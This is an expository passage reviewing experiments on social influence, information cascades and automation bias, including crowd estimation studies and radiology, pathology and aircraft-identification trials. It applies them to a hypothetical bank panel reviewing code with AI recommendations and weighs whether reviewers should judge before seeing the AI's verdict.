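Individual accuracy seems to improve quickly. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2016) had groups of six estimate proportions over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second, and then only to 9.8 in the third.

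### Why the starting point matters

In Zurich the collective error fell slightly, mostly when students saw the group's average. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to their choice of questions. The average students saw was the arithmetic mean, which a few huge guesses had pushed up, while the geometric mean of the first estimates was too low on all six questions. Students with low guesses raised them towards the higher figure, which happened to be the right direction.

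*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) reports a simulation of 100 people who repeatedly revise their estimates. Each person moves towards the group's current average but is also drawn back towards their own first estimate. They get no feedback about the true answer.

If three people guess 10, 100 and 1,000, the geometric mean is 100 and the arithmetic mean is 370. When everyone moves halfway to 370, the guesses become 190, 235 and 685, and the geometric mean rises to about 313. Taking the geometric mean as the group's answer, this influence removes nearly all of the error if the truth is 300, but the same influence makes an exactly correct answer wrong if the truth is 100.

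Mavrodiev and colleagues found that the effect of social influence depended on where a group started. Groups that started far too low gained from strong influence, while those that started slightly too low gained from a little influence but overshot with more. Groups that started too high only became less accurate. Influence pulls guesses upward more strongly when they are more diverse, because wider scatter puts the arithmetic mean further above the geometric mean.

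This upward drift occurs only when guesses are skewed and people see the arithmetic mean of those guesses, so there would be much less of it in the bank's scores from 0 to 100. Even with such scores, if nobody learns anything about the truth, influence moves the group regardless of where the truth is, so whether it helps depends on where the group began.

Mavrodiev and colleagues write that the groups' distance from the truth increased in the Zurich experiment, but the original article, which Schweitzer also co-wrote, reports a small decrease.

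Group accuracy also depends on who influences whom. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 34 groups of 40 people that compared centralised and decentralised networks. In centralised networks, a few people in prominent positions controlled the flow of information, and the group's accuracy depended entirely on how accurate those people were. In decentralised networks, everyone had equal influence, and the average belief became more accurate after people communicated.

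Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They found that the effect of network centralisation depends on how the group's initial estimates are distributed, which fits what Mavrodiev and colleagues saw in their simulation.

### When people answer in turn

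The Zurich students answered at the same time. When people answer one after another, an early mistake can persist, as in the cascade that Ann, Bob and Carol started. An example with two urns lets us calculate how reliable such a cascade is. Urn R holds two red balls and one blue, and urn B holds two blue and one red. Someone tosses a coin to pick an urn and keeps the choice secret. People then come up one at a time, draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and say aloud which urn they think it came from.

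Each red ball doubles the odds for urn R, and each blue ball halves them. Assume that anyone who finds the odds even goes by their own ball, instead of tossing a coin as Bob did. If the first two people say "R", both must have drawn red, and the odds are 4 to 1. A blue ball would only cut them to 2 to 1, so everyone after that says "R" whatever they draw. If nine people in a row say "R", the odds that they are right are still 4 to 1, whereas nine independent answers would give odds of 512 to 1.

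In each successive pair of draws, both balls are the right colour four times in nine and the wrong colour once in nine. Otherwise the two balls cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. In a long line, a cascade therefore settles on the right urn 80% of the time. This is more accurate than one person judging from one ball (about 67%) but less accurate than the majority of nine people voting in secret (about 86%).

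Real people do not follow this arithmetic so strictly. Simoiu and colleagues tested how much early answers matter in practice by putting 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, from the populations of countries to the breeds of dogs, to 1,707 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected about 510,000 responses. They randomly assigned respondents to one of four conditions. Some saw no other answers, some saw the three most recent answers, some saw three answers from the most confident respondents, and the rest saw a running consensus. The consensus was the median so far for numerical questions and the most popular options for multiple-choice ones.

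The researchers took the median or the most popular option as the crowd's answer. They ranked it against the answers of individuals who had not seen anyone else's. A rank of 60 means the crowd did better than 60% of those individuals.

| What respondents saw | Multiple choice: crowd right | Multiple choice: crowd's rank | Numerical: average relative error | Numerical: crowd's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
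| Nothing | 72% | 60 | 0.22 | 66 |
| Three most recent answers | 72% | 60 | 0.17 | 69 |
| Three most confident answers | 71% | 59 | 0.16 | 67 |
| Running consensus | 67% | 57 | 0.19 | 63 |

Only showing people the running consensus harmed the crowd's performance. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered the crowd's accuracy by five percentage points. On numerical questions, the crowd's rank fell by three points, but its average relative error was lower than when people saw nothing. The two measures may differ because a few very large errors can dominate an average of errors but not an average of ranks. Simoiu and colleagues report significance tests only for the ranks. They also scored the crowd over all 20 questions on a subject. By that measure, the consensus lowered the crowd's rank from 87 to 80 on multiple-choice subjects, while the drop from 86 to 81 on numerical subjects could have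 been chance.

The damage came from bad starts, which were a matter of luck because the first three people to answer each question saw no one else's answers. After a bad start, crowds that saw the running consensus did not recover, even though the display showed how many answers it was based on. Crowds in the other two conditions did recover. A plausible reason is that an early mistake soon drops off a display of recent answers, whereas a running tally keeps the mistake, and each person who copies it adds to the count.

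Simoiu and colleagues call these episodes cascades and also say that respondents anchored on the consensus, but the two explanations can't be distinguished with their data. Respondents answered only once, after seeing the display, so nobody knows whether they gave up a view of their own or never formed one. The bank would have the same problem if it collected votes only after showing the recommendation.

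### Talking it over

Lorenz and colleagues let people exchange numbers but not reasons. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that this was why the Zurich groups had gained so little. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In one condition, students answered twice on their own. In the other two, groups of eight to ten saw one another's first estimates and discussed each question in an online chat for 90 seconds before privately answering again. Students in one of these two conditions earned money for their own accuracy, and students in the other earned it for the accuracy of their group's median.

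In both discussion conditions, second estimates were significantly more accurate than first ones on 12 of the 16 questions, while students working alone were no more accurate the second time on any question. Among students paid for individual accuracy, the median error for the Earth's circumference at the equator fell from 20,500 miles before the discussion to 7,099 afterwards. These are individual errors, and discussion also narrowed the spread of estimates on most questions. Some of the gain may therefore be the kind that Farrell found, in which individual estimates improve but their average does not.

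In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) measured the accuracy of the crowd's combined answer. They asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions, after which everyone answered all eight alone again.

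The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial estimates. Answering a second time reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on questions that people had not discussed, so the gain did not come from simply answering again.

Simple rules for combining the initial estimates don't seem to explain the gain from discussion. Navajas and colleagues tried seven, such as taking the median or giving confident people more weight, and the discussions produced more accurate answers than any of them. When they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their agreement.

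Members of each group converged, as in Zurich, but different groups moved further apart, which made the crowd more accurate. Averaging the final estimates of people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging those of the same number of people who had shared groups. When one group talked itself into a mistake, the mistake did not spread to the others. Similarly, three AI systems with independent errors would each mislead only a third of the bank's reviewers.

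Simoiu and colleagues describe research by Koriat in which discussion improved accuracy on questions where individuals did better than chance, and reduced it on questions where they did worse. A panel most needs help with the second kind of question, because its majority is already likely to be wrong.

### Following a better source

The Zurich students saw only what their own group believed, but Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, added knowledge from outside the group. Participants estimated quantities they knew very little about, saw the geometric mean of one or three earlier answers, and then revised their estimates. The experimenters secretly included virtual participants who always gave the true value. There were 0, 5, 15 or 80 of these virtual experts for every 20 people, so they made up between 0% and 80% of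 the sequence.

Revising did not significantly improve the group's median answer when there were no virtual experts. As the share of virtual experts rose, the median moved closer to the truth, even though the typical participant gave the figure on the screen only 34% of the weight and their own estimate the rest.

Many participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on the figure they were shown. Those who kept their first estimates had been the most accurate group before seeing the figure, but when virtual experts made up 43% or 80% of the sequence, those who adopted the figure ended up more accurate.

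Participants could not tell an expert's answer from anyone else's, so they could not adopt the good figures and reject the bad ones. The groups improved mainly because the information they saw was better on average, which is like raising the AI's accuracy, q, in the opinion-leader model.

Confident participants changed their answers less, and they were also more accurate to begin with. This can improve an average even if everyone sees the same figure. Suppose three reviewers score a change at 50, 65 and 80, and the right score is 50. If the first is confident and keeps her score while the other two move halfway to the mean of 65, the mean falls to 62.5. The same process may explain why groups whose members have equal influence can become more accurate by communicating.

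Less reassuringly, participants gave the social figure more weight the further it was from their own estimate, up to a gap of about two and a half orders of magnitude. This is sensible for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but it means that people can give a wildly wrong figure more weight than a slightly wrong one. Jayles and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used questions people knew more about, found otherwise.

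Their computer model also predicted that groups would sometimes do best with information that was slightly too high, because people tend to underestimate large quantities. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) tested a related idea on 216 students in groups of twelve. Each student answered 36 questions, saw between one and eleven other members' estimates, and answered again. The experimenters selected these estimates at random, from around the group's median, or from around a point above it.

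They set this higher point using a pattern in earlier data, where the logarithm of a group's median was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth. If a group's median was 10,000, whose logarithm is 4, they divided 4 by 0.9 and picked estimates near 28,000. Collective accuracy improved most with these shifted selections. The method requires knowing how people usually err on such questions, but not the answer itself. It works on the same principle as the AI with an opposing bias that Shirasuna and colleagues tested, though here every figure came from another person.

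### How people can tell who is right

In these experiments, researchers chose which answers people saw. When people have to find the better source themselves, they need some sign of who is right.

Feedback about the truth is the most direct sign of which answer is accurate. Simoiu and colleagues describe a contest to guess the number of sweets in which people who saw the previous guess, the mean or a random guess tended to guess too high. When the researchers showed them the best guess so far, the median came back to 795, which National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* calls "respectable". But only someone who already knows the number of sweets can identify the best guess.

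Records of past performance are easier to get. Simoiu and colleagues also describe a fantasy football game in which many players would have done better by copying someone with a good record. Their own data suggest that this works when some people are consistently good at the task. Some respondents were consistently good at estimating the populations of countries, and the crowd could not beat them. Hardly anyone was consistently good at estimating retail prices, so a track record would identify mostly lucky guessers there, whereas it would identify real experts on populations.

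Evidence is mixed on whether confidence indicates accuracy. Confidence correlated with accuracy in the 2017 experiment by Jayles and colleagues, but showing people the most confident answers did not significantly improve the crowds' performance in Simoiu's study. In the Zurich experiment, people grew more confident as their answers converged, whether or not their group was right. Confidence is probably most informative when people state it before they see anyone else's answer.

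*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve the group's estimate. An organiser can measure that resistance only by recording people's answers before they see anyone else's, which is another practical argument for having overseers judge before they see the AI recommendation.

People do not always use good signs of competence. *Crowd control*, by Jayles and colleagues, cites evidence that people tend to weigh everyone's opinion equally even when some members of a group are more competent, which makes the group's decisions worse. Reasons that others can check may help more. Jayles and colleagues' 2017 paper cites research showing that groups usually adopt a correct answer if one member can demonstrate it, and tend to go with the majority if nobody can. A reviewer who finds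 the faulty line of code can persuade colleagues much more easily than one who only feels uneasy about the file.

### From other people's answers to an AI's

The bank's AI is more like a virtual expert than like the average shown to the Zurich students. An AI's verdict can add something the group didn't already believe, which the average of the students' own answers could not, so the Zurich groups' failure to improve is a poor guide to what AI advice will do. But the virtual experts were never wrong. Using their model, Jayles and colleagues predicted that false information would harm the group once it was far enough from the truth and common enough, but they did not test this on people.

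An AI that advises every reviewer is at the centre of a network, like the few people whose errors can become the group's. Its position is more extreme than theirs because the reviewers' opinions don't reach it. A wrong verdict from the AI stays on all nine screens and persists like a bad early consensus, but it can take hold without reviewers first copying one another.

*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) gave 216 people 42 estimation questions and showed them either several other people's estimates or the geometric mean of those estimates. Participants followed the mean more than the separate estimates, and the difference grew with the number of estimates, although accuracy improved by similar amounts in both cases. Separate estimates reveal disagreement, and in *Crowd control* people relied less on estimates that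 were far apart. An AI verdict of "approve" usually shows no disagreement, so reviewers may give it more weight than they would give a divided set of colleagues. This is an inference, since these participants knew that the figures came from other people.

Reviewers also have fewer clues about whether a verdict is sound. They may know that the AI was right on 85% of past changes, but they can't tell from that figure whether today's verdict is right. The bank may learn that a change was flawed only when the software fails, months after the vote. Unlike the people guessing at Swiss crime figures, however, reviewers have a file full of evidence that they can check.

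Separate discussions may lose their advantage when everyone has seen the same recommendation. The groups that Navajas and colleagues studied started from their members' unaided estimates, and their errors differed in direction. If the bank showed nine reviewers the same wrong "approve" and then split them into three groups of three, the groups would all start from the same mistake.

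## How often single reviewers follow a wrong recommendation

A wrong "approve" can mislead the bank's whole panel only if individual reviewers tend to follow it. Researchers have measured that tendency by giving people advice that was sometimes wrong and letting them decide alone. The published rates vary greatly, partly because the people and tasks differ and partly because each team used a different denominator.

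### From cockpits to mammograms

Research on automation bias began in aviation, with experiments such as Skitka's simulated cockpit, and later moved into medicine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

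| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists rated every image with a suggestion in view, so these figures don't measure how many of them changed their minds. In the notation of the opinion-leader model, the gap between the two columns is h(1 − p) + fp. This is an average of the hit rate h, weighted by how often a radiologist would have been wrong alone, and the false alarm rate f, weighted by how often they would have been right. The gap is 0.60 for the inexperienced group and 0.37 for the very experienced one. If both groups would have rated 70% of the images correctly without help, and the 12 images were no harder than the rest, the false alarm rates would be about 72% and 35%.

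For a panel, the right-hand column matters more than either rate because it gives the chance that a member is right when the AI is wrong. That chance is below one half in all three groups, so a larger panel's majority would be wrong more often on these images. If the 12 images were equally hard, a majority of nine inexperienced radiologists would choose the correct category about 2% of the time, compared with 39% for nine very experienced ones.

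*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The researchers also chose its error rate of 12 in 40.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the unaided readings that Dratsch's experiment lacks. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers correctly called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it, so at least 12 of the 19 correct ratings (63%) moved towards the AI's false finding. The number of correct readings fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. These percentages are rough because there were only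 30 readings at each experience level.

Unlike those false findings, which invited commission errors, a wrong all-clear such as the bank's mistaken "approve" invites omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on a further experiment, reports that radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71%, but fell to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the relevant images, which is consistent with the AI's all-clear replacing part of their own search.

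### Correct judgments that wrong advice overturned

In a pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues measured how many correct judgments experts changed to wrong ones after seeing an AI's estimate. All 28 experts saw the same 20 images and the same AI estimates. The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum that direct DNA sequencing requires.

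In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of about 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 estimates. The false alarm rate must be higher, because it counts only cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had first been right. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side of the line for five images and the experts had first judged those images correctly 80% of the time, there were 112 such cases, and the false alarm rate was 34%.

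Some of the 67 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is difficult, the aided round came weeks after the unaided one, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how much answers change without the AI.

The AI did make the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the switches across the 25% line did slightly more harm than good, so advice that improves estimates may still worsen the yes-or-no decisions that depend on them.

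*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In each trial, the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

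In the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the rates for trials with wrong advice alone, which were 18.2% and 8.3%. These trials still include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had no right answer to switch from. In the practice rounds, the public was right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the experiment were equally accurate, the public abandoned about 35% of its right answers when the advice was wrong, and the cadets about 11%.

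The public's behaviour can be described as a rate of 9%, 18% or 35%. Only the 35% rate is comparable with the false alarm rate in the opinion-leader model, which had a limit of 28.6% for large panels of reviewers who are each right 70% of the time when judging alone.

Cadets may also have resisted wrong advice more than the public partly because they were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice trials give only a crude measure of skill. Timing may also have contributed, because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

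Both groups changed their answers about as often for the human analyst as for the AI. Much of the apparent automation bias in this experiment might therefore be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

### Mistakes that most people miss

An average rate can hide large differences between cases. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored the last seven, which were the same for all participants and included four wrong figures.

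People caught a misspelt or invented figure 82% of the time, and a figure taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions about 77% of the time. When the figure appeared in the right place but broke the task's rules about what to count, they caught it only 31% of the time. One correct suggestion, for a table from BlackBerry, also required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it.

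Everyone judged the same suggestions, so these percentages are enough to calculate how a panel would do. The last column below assumes a panel of nine randomly chosen participants working separately.

| Suggestion | One person is right | A majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: misspelt or invented figure | 82% | 99% |
| Wrong: another year or category | 77% | 97% |
| Wrong: breaks the task's rules | 31% | 11% |
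| Right: needs specialist knowledge | 21% | 2% |

Across the four wrong suggestions, one person catches 67% of the errors and a panel of nine catches 76%. If all four errors were equally hard to catch, the panel would catch 86%. By voting, the panel catches almost all the errors that most people notice but fewer of the others than one person would, so its remaining mistakes are concentrated among the errors that most people miss.

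The experiment had no condition without AI suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that the AI caused these errors. People might have misapplied the counting rules just as often on their own, because some shared errors come from the difficulty of the case. The BlackBerry table supports this explanation. Most people rejected a correct suggestion there, and they can't have made that error by following the AI.

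Beck and colleagues cite Fort and Sagot's finding that people correcting a machine's labels make more systematic errors, while people labelling from scratch make more random ones. They also warn that agreement between labellers may overstate quality when all of them have seen the same suggestions.

### Experience, workload and attitudes to AI

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They also did as well as the other groups when the suggestion was right.

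The pathology experiment is harder to interpret. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of professional experience. More experienced experts may be better at spotting bad advice, or they may just take less advice of any kind. Taking less advice would lower both the false alarm rate and the hit rate, and Rosbach and colleagues note that experts may underuse accurate advice.

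The same experts judged half the images with a ten-second countdown. After seeing the AI's recommendation, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Reliance on the AI was also higher with the countdown, at 0.54 compared with 0.48. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to rule out an effect of time pressure on how often errors occur. The larger errors are still a concern for a panel that averages its members' scores, because each one moves the mean further.

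People rejected fewer suggestions when doing so took extra work. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These participants let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower. The extra step seems to have made them more willing to accept any suggestion, without making them worse at telling good ones from bad.

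That shift would hurt the bank if a missed flaw does more damage than a needless rejection. Requiring a written justification for every "reject" but not for "approve" would push all nine reviewers toward approving. Beck and colleagues propose having some people judge the suggestions and others correct the rejected ones.

About 1,200 of Beck's participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with more negative views of AI caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. This correlation may not hold everywhere, since participants' beliefs about AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice in Kahn's experiment. If it does hold, an organisation that staffs its panels with AI enthusiasts will get reviewers who tend to miss the same errors. Beck and colleagues raise this concern about AI researchers who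 evaluate AI systems.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy. Neither did making the first three suggestions wrong, which might have put people on their guard, though three suggestions may be too few to change anyone's trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore be more likely to follow a wrong recommendation from a better AI, even though it makes fewer of them.

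### Learning from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether practising physicians learn to distrust a faulty AI once they see the consequences. The physicians treated fictitious patients, whom an AI system had wrongly classified as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well, and equally well for both groups. In the second, it didn't work for either group.

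The physicians had the information they needed to discover this, but Vinas and colleagues report that the physicians trusted the AI's classifications in both experiments. In the second, the physicians did not even realise that the treatment was useless.

The experiments tested what physicians came to believe about groups of patients, not whether they switched answers on single cases, so they do not give a hit rate or a false alarm rate. A mistaken belief may be worse for a panel than a mistaken answer. If the bank's AI wrongly labels one supplier's code as safe and the reviewers all come to believe it, they may approve that supplier's flawed changes even when the AI is switched off.

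### Ignoring good advice, and counting evidence twice

People also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research by Soll and Larrick in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, although moving halfway is generally sensible. People seem more willing to follow algorithms. In a study by Pálfi and colleagues, general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. But Beck and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided it afterwards, even when it outperformed humans.

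Kahn and colleagues report substantial underreliance, with both the cadets and the public rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier trials. That figure is probably misleading. The count appears to include every easier trial with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of them. If so, people would have had to reject correct advice about nine times in ten to reach 45%. More likely, the figure includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

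Underreliance makes an individual reviewer less accurate, but it can help a panel that averages its scores, because the average then contains more of the reviewers' own information. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.5 on the AI was best for each reviewer but not for the panel. Lowering the weight to 0.3 would raise each reviewer's squared error from 50 to 58 but cut the panel's from 27.8 to 14.4.

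Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. Giving the AI little weight does not correct the second mistake. Suppose one of the bank's reviewers finds a suspicious function, which makes the odds 2 to 1 that the change is flawed. The AI, which is right four times in five, recommends rejecting the change. If the AI used different evidence, the odds become 8 to 1. If it relied on the same function and had already taken into account everything the reviewer saw, the odds are only 4 to 1. A reviewer who ignores the overlap counts the function twice and becomes too confident.

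Overlap does more damage in a panel. In the earlier example, the AI was as accurate as each reviewer, and something in the files misled all nine reviewers in the same way. Their unaided mean had a squared error of 37.8. If the AI isn't misled, the panel's mean is most accurate when every reviewer gives the AI a weight of 0.27, which lowers the squared error to 27.4. If the AI is misled as well, the best weight is only 0.10, and the squared error falls only to 37.0.

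For a reviewer working alone, the best weight is 0.5 whether or not the AI shares the reviewer's blind spot. A reviewer who overlooks the overlap can therefore still choose the right weight and only be too sure of the answer. For a panel, the same mistake can lead to the wrong weight. If the bank assumed no overlap and trained its reviewers to use a weight of 0.27, but the AI shared their blind spot, the panel's squared error would be about 39, slightly worse than with no advice.

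A reviewer can't easily tell from one file whether the AI agrees because it has found independent support or because it shares the reviewer's bad reason. To find out, the bank would have to compare the AI's errors with the errors its reviewers make without the AI over many files.

### From one reviewer to a panel

Suppose nine reviewers would each judge a set of files correctly without help, but the AI's advice is wrong on every file and each reviewer follows it on 20% of them, a false alarm rate of 20%. If each file has a 20% chance of misleading each reviewer, independently, the majority is wrong on about 2% of files. If the same fifth of the files misleads all nine, the majority is wrong on 20%. The average false alarm rate is the same in both cases, so a study that reports only that average can't distinguish them.

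To tell them apart, researchers must give many people the same wrong advice on the same cases and report the results case by case. They also need unaided judgments to separate errors caused by the AI from errors people would have made anyway.

| Experiment | What it measures | Did everyone get wrong advice on the same cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Accuracy after right and wrong advice, but not the hit rate or false alarm rate | Apparently, on 12 mammograms |
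| Rosbach and colleagues | Switches in both directions, from which both rates could be calculated | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | Switches in both directions, which give a rough false alarm rate | No, chance decided in each trial |
| Beck and colleagues | Acceptance of right and wrong suggestions, but not the hit rate or false alarm rate | Yes, on four of the seven scored tables |
| Vinas and colleagues | Trust in the AI's classifications, but neither rate | The AI misclassified patients for all the physicians |

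Kahn's design randomly assigns bad advice to trials, which makes it good for measuring how advice affects individuals. But it also means that participants see the AI's mistakes on different trials. Combining nine participants' answers would therefore make a panel look safer than the bank's, where all nine reviewers see the same wrong verdict. The pathology data come closest to what the bank needs, because the same experts judged the same images with and without the same AI estimates.

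The experiments also used advice that was wrong far more often than an organisation would tolerate from a working system. This lets researchers observe many errors quickly, but it may make people warier than they would be after months of good advice. All the participants decided alone, whereas a reviewer who knows that eight colleagues are checking the same file may check it less carefully. Only experiments with groups, such as those on two-person flight crews, can measure that effect.

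## Whether the timing and form of the recommendation matter

The bank can't prevent every wrong verdict from the AI, but it can choose when reviewers see a verdict and what they see with it. A better design widens the gap between how often reviewers adopt the AI's advice when it is right (the hit rate) and how often they adopt it when it is wrong (the false alarm rate). Lowering the false alarm rate is not enough, because reviewers who ignored the AI would bring it to zero but gain nothing from the AI's right verdicts.

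### Judging before or after seeing the verdict

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to assess the guilt of three defendants. All the testimony in each case pointed the same way. A fictitious AI system agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. One group judged each defendant and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. The other group did these two steps in reverse order. Everyone rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

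In the case with wrong advice, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. Wrong advice therefore did harm, but this comparison doesn't show that judging first protected anyone from it. When the judgment-first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, their accuracy fell to 43%. The recommendation-first group scored 34% at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. When they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, 31% of the judgment-first group got all three right, compared with 30% of the recommendation-first group.

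Few people adopted the AI's wrong assessment. At that step in the first experiment, 25 of the 150 participants gave the AI's answer and 58 gave the correct one, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". In the judgment-first group, correct answers fell from 49 to 32 after people saw the advice, but only 10 people then agreed with the AI. Wrong advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them. If the bank's reviewers could abstain, the panel might lose correct votes without gaining as many wrong ones.

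Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation does not always reduce agreement with it. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) recruited people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether offenders would be rearrested, with help from a statistical risk tool. People who recorded an estimate before seeing the tool's ended up closer to it than people who saw it from the start, perhaps because they noticed the gap and felt they should close it. However, they rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. Participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each case, so reviewers who study a file at length may behave differently.

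Green and Chen had used a similar task in 2019, and Agudo and colleagues report that accuracy in that study was highest when people judged first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues call that gain marginal in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Their own study compared the two orders among professionals, asking 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, and eight saw them after recording a provisional diagnosis.

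| | Recommendation first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on less disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on less disputed findings | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

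Judging first made the radiologists a little less accurate when the AI was right and a little more accurate when it was wrong, as expected if they just took less of its advice. These differences are small for an experiment with so few people. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% with the recommendation first and 90% with judgment first, while the AI alone scored 94%.

Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation did not slow the radiologists down, but those who did so liked the AI less and gave it lower ratings for speed and confidence. Anchoring on the AI's flags was weakest for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of these flagged findings when they saw the recommendation first and 65% when they judged first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

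*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found a clearer benefit from answering before seeing the AI's answer. Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. Agudo and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, people who answered first were more accurate and agreed with it less than people who saw its answer first. Those who answered first still followed some wrong advice.

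Buçinca and colleagues call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. Other versions make people ask for the advice or wait for it to load. In their experiment, forcing designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. People tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, so a forcing design might help some of the bank's reviewers much more than others.

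### What a first answer preserves, and why people cling to it

Voting first makes each reviewer form some view from the file, and the bank keeps a record of that view even if the reviewer later abandons it. But people may defend an answer because they have already given it. The veterinary radiologists who judged first made 10,560 provisional diagnoses and changed only 70. They kept about 95% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's flags. The AI was more accurate than they were, and the published figures imply that it was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, so the radiologists could have gained a good deal by reconsidering.

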